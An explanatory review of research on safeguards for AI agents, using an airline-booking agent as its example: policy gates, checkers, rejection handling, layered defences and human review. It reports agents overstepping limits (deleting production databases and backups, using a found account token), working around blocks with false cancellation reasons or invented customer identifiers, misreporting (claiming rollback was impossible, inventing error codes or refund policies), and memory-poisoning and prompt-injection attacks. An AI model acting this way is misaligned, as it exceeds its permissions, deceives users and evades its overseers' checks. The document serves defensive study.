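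Their benchmark, PhantomPolicy, has 60 such risky cases and 60 similar ones in which the action is allowed. In April 2026, they reported that five models each broke the policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 nano and the older GPT-5 mini. The system prompt told the agents to be proactive and avoid unnecessary questions, which probably raised the number of violations.

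Wu and Gong then added the organization's general rules to the prompt, but still withheld facts such as which file was restricted. Violations in the risky cases fell from 286 of 300 to 122 of 300. The effect varied greatly by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still broke the policy in 15 of 60 cases, and GPT-5.4 nano in 51. Without the facts that decided each case, the agents could only become more cautious or guess from hints in the request. The study didn't count unfinished work, so it doesn't show how many permitted requests the agents refused.

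Wu and Gong also built a checker called Sentinel, which has access to the hidden facts. It stores the organization's people, documents and projects as a graph, with labels such as "internal" or "no longer employed". For each action that sends, shares or deletes something, it does the following:

1. It translates the tool call into changes to the graph, such as data flowing from a document to a recipient.
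2. It applies those changes to a temporary copy.
3. It tests the copy against seven rules, for example that internal data must not reach an outsider.
4. It allows the action, blocks it or asks the user.

Sentinel also records what the agent has read. If the agent reads an internal financial report and later tries to email a summary to an outside partner, Sentinel blocks the email, even though the agent was allowed to read the report.

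Sentinel classified 93.0% of the recorded runs correctly, compared with 68.8% for a checker that only searched the visible content for signs like salary terms and sums of money. Sentinel caught 88% of the violations, and the content checker caught 40%. The content checker was deliberately simple, so a commercial product might do better, but no checker can detect a restriction by analyzing text if the restriction does not appear there.

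Sentinel had complete information when it reached 93.0%. Wu and Gong built its model of the organization together with the benchmark, so the model contained every fact needed to judge the 60 risky cases. Sentinel still missed 37 violations, mostly because its rules did not cover certain cases or because it asked the user instead of blocking.

Real records are less complete. In a separate experiment, Sentinel caught all the planned violations when its graph contained every fact. It caught 87% on average after Wu and Gong deleted a random 10% of the entries, and 52% after they deleted half. Deleting just the outside contact with the most connections lowered the share caught by 23 points, so an operator should complete the most-used records first.

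Records also have to be current. The airline's gate has to check whether a customer has flown, which the airline may record in its boarding system rather than in the booking database. If the gate relied on a copy of the boarding records that updates overnight, a business-class customer could fly out in the morning and cancel the whole trip for a refund that afternoon.

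## What happens after an action is blocked

A gate that rejects a forbidden cancellation keeps the database correct, but the customer still needs an answer. The gate can only block actions, so the agent has to choose the next step, and it can still choose the wrong one.

### Safe success, unsafe success and failure

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, classify each run by whether the final database is correct and whether the agent broke a rule on the way. For run $i$ of $n$, let $R_i$ be 1 if the database is correct and $V_i$ be 1 if the agent broke a rule, and 0 otherwise. Then

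$$\text{safe success} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i(1-V_i), \qquad \text{unsafe success} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_iV_i$$

Every other run is a failure.

Suppose an insured customer is ill, and the agent cancels the booking without first getting the explicit yes that the policy requires. An ordinary benchmark score counts this as a success because the booking should have been cancelled. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) present *NOMOS*, a system that turns a written policy into a gate. Without the gate, 52 of the 239 runs scored as successful on τ²-bench's retail tasks contained a policy violation.

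### Four responses to a rejection

If the gate rejects the cancellation for the customer who lies about the booking date, the agent ideally corrects itself. Sah and colleagues recorded a nearly identical run. The customer claimed to have booked ten hours earlier, but the record showed an older basic-economy booking without insurance. A checker rejected the agent's plan to cancel and refund the booking. The agent then explained the refusal, kept to the record when the customer insisted, and transferred the case to a person, which the benchmark scored as correct.

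Other agents repeat the rejected call. On one of the airline tasks that Reddy and colleagues tested, gpt-4o-mini repeatedly received the same rejection and failed all five runs. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that returned only a notice that the call had not run. One small model sent 271 blocked calls but attempted only 141 different actions in them.

The agent may also reach the same result by another route. The airline's gate reads the reason for cancelling from the tool call, so if an insured customer has merely changed plans, the agent could resend the call with "health" as the reason. The airline can prevent this by having the customer choose the reason from a menu and sending that choice directly to the gate, not through the model. In a retail run without a checker, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with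 the postcode 12345. The tool returned an account, and the run ended as an unsafe success.

Fourth, the agent may hand the case to a person, which avoids a forbidden cancellation as long as that person checks the case properly.

### The verifier tax

Sah and colleagues tested two small open models in three designs on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench. They ran every task three times with each combination of model and design, for 2,970 runs in all. In the first design, tool calls ran immediately. The second added a planning step and a checker that could reject a call and return it with a reason. The third also gave the checker explicit policy rules. The same model did the planning, acting and checking.

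| Model and tasks | No checker: all successes | No checker: safe | Checker with rules: all successes | Checker with rules: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The second design did about as well as the third, and its best safe success rate was 5.3%. Safe success was very low in every setting, but the checkers did not cause this, since the rate was at most 2.6% without them.

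The paper's introduction and conclusion say that checkers stopped forbidden actions in up to 94% of episodes (whole runs). The detailed results define this figure, 94.1% for GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, as the share of forbidden proposals stopped. They list at most 188 interventions in 345 runs for that model, too few for 94.1% to be a share of runs. The difference matters because a checker that rejects a forbidden call three times and then lets it through has stopped 75% of the proposals, but the forbidden action still happens.

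After three rejections in a row, the software in this experiment ran the agent's last proposal, which a strict gate would never do. This happened in only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a checker, and counting all 28 as failures would remove one success. The software therefore can't guarantee that only approved actions run, but this doesn't explain the poor results.

The checker's instructions are a more likely explanation. The most common violation in retail was using invented identifiers, but the checker's prompt required it to approve every tool that searches for a customer, so it would have had to approve the search for John Doe. Sah and colleagues propose a program that rejects any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result, but did not test one.

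They also report that agents' recovery rates after an intervention ranged from almost zero to 21%. This measure counts unsafe successes as recoveries, and it should be compared with how often agents succeed without an intervention. Agents succeeded in 21.3% of runs with neither a rejection nor a tool error, 18.7% of runs with only a rejection, and 7.7% of runs with both. The runs with rejections may have involved harder tasks, but these agents usually failed even when nothing blocked them.

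The "tax" is the extra computation that checking requires. The designs with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the first design, but some of the increase came from the added planning step. Checking with ordinary code takes far less computation. The gate in *NOMOS* took about 3 microseconds per decision. An average airline run took 20.1 seconds without the gate, 21.3 seconds with it, and 37.1 seconds with a language model as the checker.

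### Why other gates raised success

Reddy and colleagues' gates raised success on the airline tasks, and so did two other systems, *NOMOS* and FORGE. FORGE checks each action against logical rules and a record of what influenced the action. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested it with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*.

| Gate and agent | Tasks | Success without the gate | Success with the gate |
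|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS, Gemma 4 26B | Airline | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| NOMOS, Gemma 4 26B | Retail | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| FORGE, average of three models | Airline | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| FORGE, average of three models | Retail | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| LeanGuard with explanations, five Qwen models | Airline, retail and telecom | 72.7% | 70.9% |

In *NOMOS*, safe success on the airline tasks rose from 32.4% to 47.6%. On the retail tasks it rose from 41.0% to 47.8%, although overall success fell slightly. The retail gain almost disappears if one confirmation from the customer can cover several changes announced together.

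FORGE blocked at least one action in 33 of its 150 combinations of airline task and model. The success rate in those 33 rose by 31.1 points, which accounts for all of the average gain. LeanGuard had fewer violations to correct. Without it, the Qwen agents made forbidden changes in at least 28 of 1,390 runs, whereas in *NOMOS* two thirds of the airline agent's changes broke a rule.

A block helps only if the rule behind it is right. Every block by Reddy and colleagues' cancellation gate was correct, so the agent always had a real mistake to fix. But one rule that a language model extracted for *NOMOS* required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the two tools that identify customers, so no agent could recover from that block. Yu and colleagues removed such rules with a program that compares each rule with the available tools. When they switched all of these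 checks off, 8 of 14 airline rules could not work.

The wording of the rejection also matters. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) blocked actions by four small models in cases where any retry would have been wrong, and varied the rejection notice.

| What the notice contained | Models that retried anyway |
|---|---|
| The record's version had changed, with a possibly outdated copy | 48.2% |
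| The record's version had changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
| A condition had failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| Which condition had failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

An error message that gives the specific reason, such as "This booking was made 13 days ago and the limit is 24 hours", should work much better than "update conflict". If the agent can still proceed, the message should also say how. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026), a study of tool errors, agents that lacked a permission recovered 53% of the time when the message named the login tool and 28% when it only asked them to re-authorize. Wording made little difference when the fault was in the agent's own call, such as a wrong format. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) likewise found that a small model could fail to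 repair a call even when the message contained everything it needed.

Stronger models generally recover more often. In Sankar and colleagues' test, when blocks came with explanations, the smallest model recovered 5 of 276 blocked actions and the largest recovered 10 of 58. An action counted as recovered only if the agent met the missing requirement and the action then ran, so correct refusals did not count. On the tasks where Reddy and colleagues' gates blocked something, gpt-5.2's success rate rose from 33.3% to 66.7%, a larger gain than gpt-4o-mini's.

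Model size alone doesn't explain the poor results in *The Verifier Tax*, because the Gemma model that improved with a gate is only slightly larger than GPT-OSS-20B. Yu and colleagues tested the effect of the checker more directly by changing only the checker and keeping the agent and the airline tasks the same. The agent succeeded about as often with one model-based checker as with their gate. With a local model as the checker, its probability of succeeding five times in a row was 16%, compared with 32% with the gate. This suggests that the quality of the check explains much of the difference between the studies, though the studies also used different versions of the benchmark and different simulated customers.

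### Blocks that should not have happened

The number of mistaken blocks depends partly on how one reads the policy. Yu and colleagues replayed successful runs recorded without a gate and found 109 calls that their gate would have refused. A separate language model judged 57 of these calls permissible. In 48 of the 57, the dispute was whether the customer has to confirm every change separately.

Three of the other nine were clear mistakes. The gate refused to move basic-economy passengers to a better cabin on the same flights, which the policy allows. A hand-written set of rules had matched all of the gate's refusals on the airline tasks, but it contained the same misreading of the policy. An airline can look for such errors before launch by replaying its own successful conversations through the gate and having someone who knows the policy review each refusal. In the telecom tasks, a replay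 exposed a rule that would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

Out-of-date data causes other mistaken blocks. Suppose the agent reads a booking, and a colleague adds a meal request before the agent cancels the booking. The booking's version number, which goes up with every change, no longer matches the one the agent saw. A version check blocks the cancellation, although the meal request is irrelevant to the policy. A condition check rereads only the facts that decide eligibility, so it allows the cancellation.

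Zheng and colleagues compared the version check and the condition check on a real database, using 1,600 harmless changes made just before the agent's action. The version check blocked 80% of the actions, and the condition check blocked none. The 80% depends on the mix of changes in the test, so it doesn't predict how often the version check would block actions at an airline. Both checks blocked the action after every dangerous change that the written conditions covered.

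The condition check is weaker when a condition is missing. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangers that the written conditions didn't cover, such as an expired approval. The condition check missed all five, and the version check caught three. Version checks also need a trustworthy version number. When the model supplied that number instead of the software doing so, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe change.

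### Verifying and replanning before acting

An agent can avoid some blocks by checking its facts first, but some checks cost more than they are worth. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, study agents that rely on facts remembered from earlier conversations. Suppose a remembered fact is wrong with probability $p$, acting on a wrong fact costs $\theta$, refusing to act costs $\kappa$, and a perfectly reliable check costs $c$. If a mistake costs more than a refusal, the expected costs are

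$$\text{act: } p\theta \qquad \text{refuse: } \kappa \qquad \text{check first: } c + p\kappa$$

Suppose the probability $p$ that an action is a mistake is 10%, a refusal costs \$20 and a check costs \$1. If a mistaken cancellation would cost \$400, acting costs \$40 on average, refusing costs \$20 and checking first costs \$3 on average, so the agent should check. If a mistaken seat preference would cost \$5, acting costs 50 cents on average, which is less than the check, so the agent should act without checking. If the check is right only 90% of the time, the agent should refuse without checking once a mistake would cost more than \$1,540, because even a favourable result would leave too much risk to justify the check.

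Looking up a booking takes almost no time, so the airline's gate can do it every time. The calculation is more useful for slow checks, such as asking for a doctor's note.

Wang and colleagues' system applies this reasoning to several facts and checks at once. In one simulated environment, where only a third of agents' initial proposed actions were safe, it let no harmful action through and spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy. In a second environment, a simplified version let harmful actions through in 7.9% of cases. Agents using it completed 28.0% of tasks, compared with 35.5% when they acted without checking.

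Other software steers the agent back to the procedure. *SkillSentry* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) learns the expected steps from instructions and past runs. It prompts the agent to replan after skipping a step, or to continue after trying to finish too early. Success rose by 24.1% on average across 15 kinds of task, and results varied less between runs. SkillSentry addresses missed steps, which a gate on actions cannot detect, but the agent can still ignore its prompts.

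Software can also search for a permitted version of a blocked call. Sankar and colleagues tried this on 252 recorded calls that their gate had blocked because of a wrong argument. The search found a permitted alternative for 88 of them, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of the alternatives changed where a refund would go. The researchers did not offer the alternatives to the agents, so the effect on success is unknown. A permitted call may also differ from what the customer wants. For example, if one booking doesn't qualify for cancellation, the search shouldn't suggest cancelling another one that does.

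### Handing the case to a person

The airline has to decide how many attempts the agent gets before a person takes over. In *The Verifier Tax*, agents rejected three times in a row got the same reason each time, so more attempts would probably not have helped. *Organizational Control Layer* (2026) sets a stricter limit for a simulated seller, which may revise a rejected offer once and then takes no action that round. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a call stays blocked once the agent runs out of retries, and a person receives the full history, including the reasons for each rejection.

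Human approval is a weak safeguard if people approve requests without checking them. If 100 forbidden cancellations reach the staff and they approve 30, the airline makes 30 forbidden cancellations even though its gate blocked all 100. The experiments with airline and retail agents used simulated customers, so they do not measure how carefully employees would check. The best evidence so far is indirect and comes from the test by Vatsa and colleagues, in which people reviewing changes to access rules made far fewer mistakes on the hardest part when they had a clear summary of the effects.

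Staff who approve most requests are not necessarily careless, because most requests may deserve approval. The airline can test how carefully staff check requests by mixing in some that it knows are forbidden, while ensuring that approving one doesn't cancel a real booking. If staff reject all 50 of these test requests, they probably approve fewer than 6% of forbidden requests.

It can also limit what people can approve. Staff are useful for judging whether a doctor's letter shows a health reason, but they don't need to overrule the recorded booking date. LeanGuard ties each customer confirmation to one exact action and one state of the record, and accepts it only once. If the airline treats staff approvals the same way, an agent can't use approval for one booking to cancel another.

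## Combining the layers

A gate on cancellations, a filter on replies, a monitor on the logs and staff who approve doubtful cases give the airline several chances to stop a mistake. Engineers call this defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that a system with several protections can stay safe even if some fail. This works only if the protections fail on different cases.

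### How misses multiply or overlap

Suppose two safeguards each miss 5% of forbidden cancellations. If their misses are independent, $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\%$ of forbidden cancellations get past both, or one in 400. But if both safeguards miss the same 4% of forbidden cancellations, at least one in 25 gets through, and the second safeguard catches only about a fifth of what the first missed.

Safeguards can miss the same errors if they share a model, a wrong rule or a missing fact. If one model both writes a tool call and reviews it, a customer's story that misled it the first time can mislead it again. If the airline's gate and its nightly audit both wrongly treat Tokyo booking times as UTC, the audit will approve every late cancellation that the gate allowed by mistake. And if the only evidence of an illness is the customer's word, adding another check will not expose a false claim.

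More layers also mean more false alarms, because a good message has to get past all of them. Five independent filters that each wrongly block 1% of good messages together block $1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%$ of them. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a guardrail with a list of permitted requests missed 47 of the 996 messages it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 36 of the other 1,004. Using lists of both permitted and forbidden requests cut the misses to 20 but raised the wrongful blocks to 82.

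### Overlap in experiments

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often checks on agents' actions miss the same cases. It tested them on 1,119 proposed actions, including 560 that a check should block. One check compared the text of each action with 174 fixed patterns, and four language models acted as judges. The table shows two pairs of checks.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
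|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Text patterns and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

To compare such pairs, Yang calculates how many independent checks would do as well. If $P$ is the share of cases that every check misses and $g$ is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates, the number is

$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}$$

For the two judges, this is $\ln 0.052 / \ln 0.105 \approx 1.3$. Any two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.6 independent checks, while the patterns combined with a judge were worth 1.8 to 2.1. Judges from different companies overlapped about as much as judges from the same company.

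A check's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to the other checks. Extra patterns for cloud services reduced the pattern checker's misses by a fifth, but every panel of three judges had already caught those cases. An airline considering a better filter should therefore count how many of the newly caught cases its other safeguards already stop.

The results also depended on how Yang counted requests for human review. One judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions when these requests counted as catches, and 9.8% when they did not. The first figure is right only if a person reviews the actions sent for review and rejects the dangerous ones.

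These results don't show that patterns and judges are independent in general. Yang found no correlation, but 560 cases were too few to rule one out, and nobody was trying to evade the checks. In the part of the test set covering systems the patterns had not been written for, they missed 53% of the dangerous actions. On another team's set of risky commands, where every check missed most cases, the patterns' and judges' misses overlapped considerably more. A gate that reads the booking record differs from a language model even more than text patterns do, so it may share fewer misses with one, but Yang did not test such a gate.

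Part of the overlap exists because some cases are hard for every judge. Yang attributes 32% to 62% of the judges' excess shared misses to difficulty, depending on how difficulty is measured. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found a similar effect when they attacked seven safeguards around two older open models. No pair of safeguards failed together measurably more often than two separate runs of the same attack both succeeded on a model with no safeguards.

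Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the complete stack. It let through more attacks than expected from the separate measurements, wherever the comparison was precise enough to tell. It also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60%. The airline should therefore measure its safeguards together as well as one at a time.

### Removing one layer at a time

Developers often estimate what a layer contributes by switching it off and counting the additional failures. The result depends on how the system then handles the cases the layer would have judged. Suppose the airline switches off a second filter that judges only doubtful replies. If the software now sends all those replies, the additional failures include every bad reply the filter would have stopped. If the software blocks them all, the filter appears to have stopped nothing.

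Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, demonstrated the problem on their own research group's gateway, which blocks hidden instructions before they reach an agent's tools. In a test with 25,000 prompts, the gateway sent 7,453 borderline cases to a classifier. Switching the classifier off changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on how they switched it off.

They then left the classifier running but replaced its verdict with a constant. A constant verdict of "harmless" could release only 152 prompts, all of them attacks, because the gateway's other rules blocked the rest. Even a perfectly accurate classifier in that position could not have unblocked a harmless prompt, and a much stronger one made almost no difference. The airline can run the same test by making a layer return "allow" for everything, then "block" for everything, and counting the decisions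 that change. Of the 19 layered defences that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed, 16 had their layers tested by removing or isolating them, and none by substituting a constant.

A layer can also go untested because an earlier one catches every problem. *MutMem* (2026) describes an attack that planted false entries in an agent's memory. Without protection, these entries were selected for 94 of 100 targets. The first layer removed all of them from the selection, the second changed nothing, and the third had nothing to remove. Testers would have to disable the first layer to find out whether the third works.

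Small tests may not be able to show how much each layer contributes. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) added protections one at a time between an agent and its data. The share of requests that the agent handled both safely and usefully rose at every step, but only one gain was distinguishable from chance. That gain was 11.3 points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 23.7.

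### A safeguard for each type of failure

Since overlapping safeguards add little, the airline should first make sure that each type of failure has a safeguard suited to it.

| What can go wrong | Technique that fits | Strongest claim | What the claim assumes | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call format | Constrained decoding, with a validator | Proved: every finished call fits the schema | The engine supports the whole schema | A valid call about the wrong booking |
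| Cancellation rule | Gate that reads the booking record | Proved: no cancellation breaks the coded conditions | The rule is right, the facts are current and no other route exists | False reasons for cancelling, and customers who qualify but get no help |
| Order of steps | Gate that keeps a record of the session | Proved: no cancellation comes before the identity check and the customer's yes | Software records both steps correctly, for example through a confirmation button | Steps that should follow, such as the refund |
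| Truth of statements | Approved texts for refunds, and a calibrated filter for the rest | Statistical: on average, at most 5% of replies contain a false claim | New replies resemble the labelled ones, and the model and prompt stay the same | Errors in the airline's own documents, and true statements that the filter removes |
| Tone | Prompt with examples, and best-of-n selection | Measured: the share of sampled replies that reviewers accept | The sample is representative and the reviewers judge well | Other models and unusual customers |
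| Unforeseen failures | Monitoring, human review and a way to undo actions | Measured: the share of planted failures that reviewers find | Real failures resemble the planted ones and leave traces in the log | The first harm, and anything the airline cannot undo |

The proved claims cover the agent's actions, but most of what it tells customers has only statistical or measured support. False statements to customers can be expensive. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of Air Canada, which was held responsible after its chatbot invented a refund policy.

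Software can apply a stricter check when an agent claims to have finished a task. Ng and colleagues propose that it accept the claim only when outside evidence confirms it. The airline could hold back "I have cancelled your booking" until the database shows the cancellation. Only two of the 12 agent systems that Ng and colleagues examined had a documented check like this.

Safeguards can also work against each other. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), from JPMorgan Chase's AI research group, found that agents invent things such as error codes when no honest answer satisfies all their rules. Suppose the airline's gate rejects a cancellation while the prompt forbids the agent from discussing internal checks, admitting a problem or referring the customer elsewhere. The agent then cannot explain the refusal truthfully without breaking a rule. The airline should make sure every rejection leaves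 the agent at least one honest reply it is allowed to give.

### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), which drew on Lemkin's own posts, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent could evidently still write to the database. Withdrawing its write permission during the freeze would have prevented the deletion, whether or not the model followed the instruction.

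The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. According to the blogger Vanlightly, Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the deleted data. Rollback was therefore the safeguard that worked, but Lemkin would not have used it if he had followed the agent's advice.

In March 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted 2.5 years of data belonging to Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club. According to OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), the agent was helping to move a website to another server when it ran destructive commands in Terraform, a tool that creates and removes servers and databases. It also deleted the backups. Requiring a person to approve each deletion might have prevented the loss, if that person read the list of what Terraform was about to remove. Backups that the agent had no permission to delete would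 have limited the damage even if the approval step failed.

In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Railway, the hosting company, published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the user's computer and sent Railway a command to delete the storage volume.

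Railway already had safeguards that could have prevented or limited this. Its website asked for confirmation and kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its programming interface, which the agent used, deleted them immediately. Railway also offered tokens limited to one project, but the agent's token gave access to the whole account. The agent therefore bypassed the check, as the airline's agent could if a second tool let it change a booking's status. Railway restored all the data and has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

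In all three cases, the agent had permission to do something its task did not require. Permissions were also central to a 13-hour disruption at AWS that Ng and colleagues describe. Reports said engineers had let Amazon's Kiro agent delete and recreate part of a live system, while Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls rather than AI. Tighter permissions could have prevented the disruption under either explanation.

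### What teams running agents do

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied working agents between April and November 2025. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 developers. Their main survey results cover the 86 systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so the number of answers varies from figure to figure.

Most of the teams limit what their agents can do. Of 60 systems, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fix the main sequence of tasks in advance. Some agents can read live systems but not change them, and others work in a sandbox where software checks their changes before release. Developers write 79% of the prompts by hand, sometimes with a model's help, and only 9% of systems use an automatic prompt optimizer.

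People do much of the checking. Of the 31 systems whose developers described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on human review, 52% on model judges and 42% on fixed rules, and many combined several methods. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark of their own and relied on user feedback or on comparing versions in live use. Several teams sent answers to an expert when a model judge had low confidence in them, and had experts read a random sample of the rest.

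LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a larger survey with 1,340 responses from late November and early December 2025, found that 57% of respondents had agents in production. About 89% of organizations could observe what their agents did, but only 52% ran tests on a fixed set of cases before deployment. Even among those with agents in production, 23% did no evaluation. If an organization monitors its agents but skips such tests, customers may be the first to encounter a new fault.

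Neither survey used a representative sample. Pan and colleagues recruited through events and their own professional networks, which probably favoured teams whose agents succeeded. LangChain sells tools for building and monitoring agents. In its survey, 63% of respondents worked in technology and about half worked at companies with fewer than 100 people. Both surveys are about a year old.

### How certain the research is

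Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing what agents may do. They rated the evidence for nine main claims with GRADE, a system from medicine with four levels: High, Moderate, Low and Very Low. Each claim started at High and lost a level for each of four weaknesses:

- limitations in the studies, such as unreleased code or tests on only one family of models;
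- conflicting results;
- tests in a setting much narrower than real use;
- imprecision, such as reliance on a single study.

Seven of the nine claims were rated Very Low. The two rated Moderate were that none of 16 tested agents scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark, and that models usually produce well-formed formulas when they translate rules into logic.

A rating of Very Low means that the reported figure probably differs substantially from what more and larger studies would find, so an airline should not expect the success rates or delays from one experiment to apply to its own system. The rating does not mean that the claim is false, and it does not weaken a proof, such as the one for Agent-C.

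The claim that enforcement lowers safe success, one of the seven, shows why the rating matters. It comes from *The Verifier Tax* alone, and even there safe success never fell with the rule-based checker. With the *NOMOS* gate, safe success rose.

The review has its own weaknesses. One person selected the studies, and the limitations section lists a risk of bias in both study selection and data extraction. In a later check, three of the authors screened 37 records from a repeated search. They agreed on most of them but found 11 relevant studies that the review had missed, ten of which existed at the time of the first search. All three also judged that three of the included studies did not meet the review's criteria. The search ended on 29 May 2026, so the review does not cover the gate experiments that Reddy and colleagues published in July or the tests of contracts from September.

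Starting every claim at High was also generous, because GRADE's own guidelines start observational studies at Low. Dantas and colleagues advise readers who prefer that standard to lower each rating by one level, which would put the two best-supported claims at Low.
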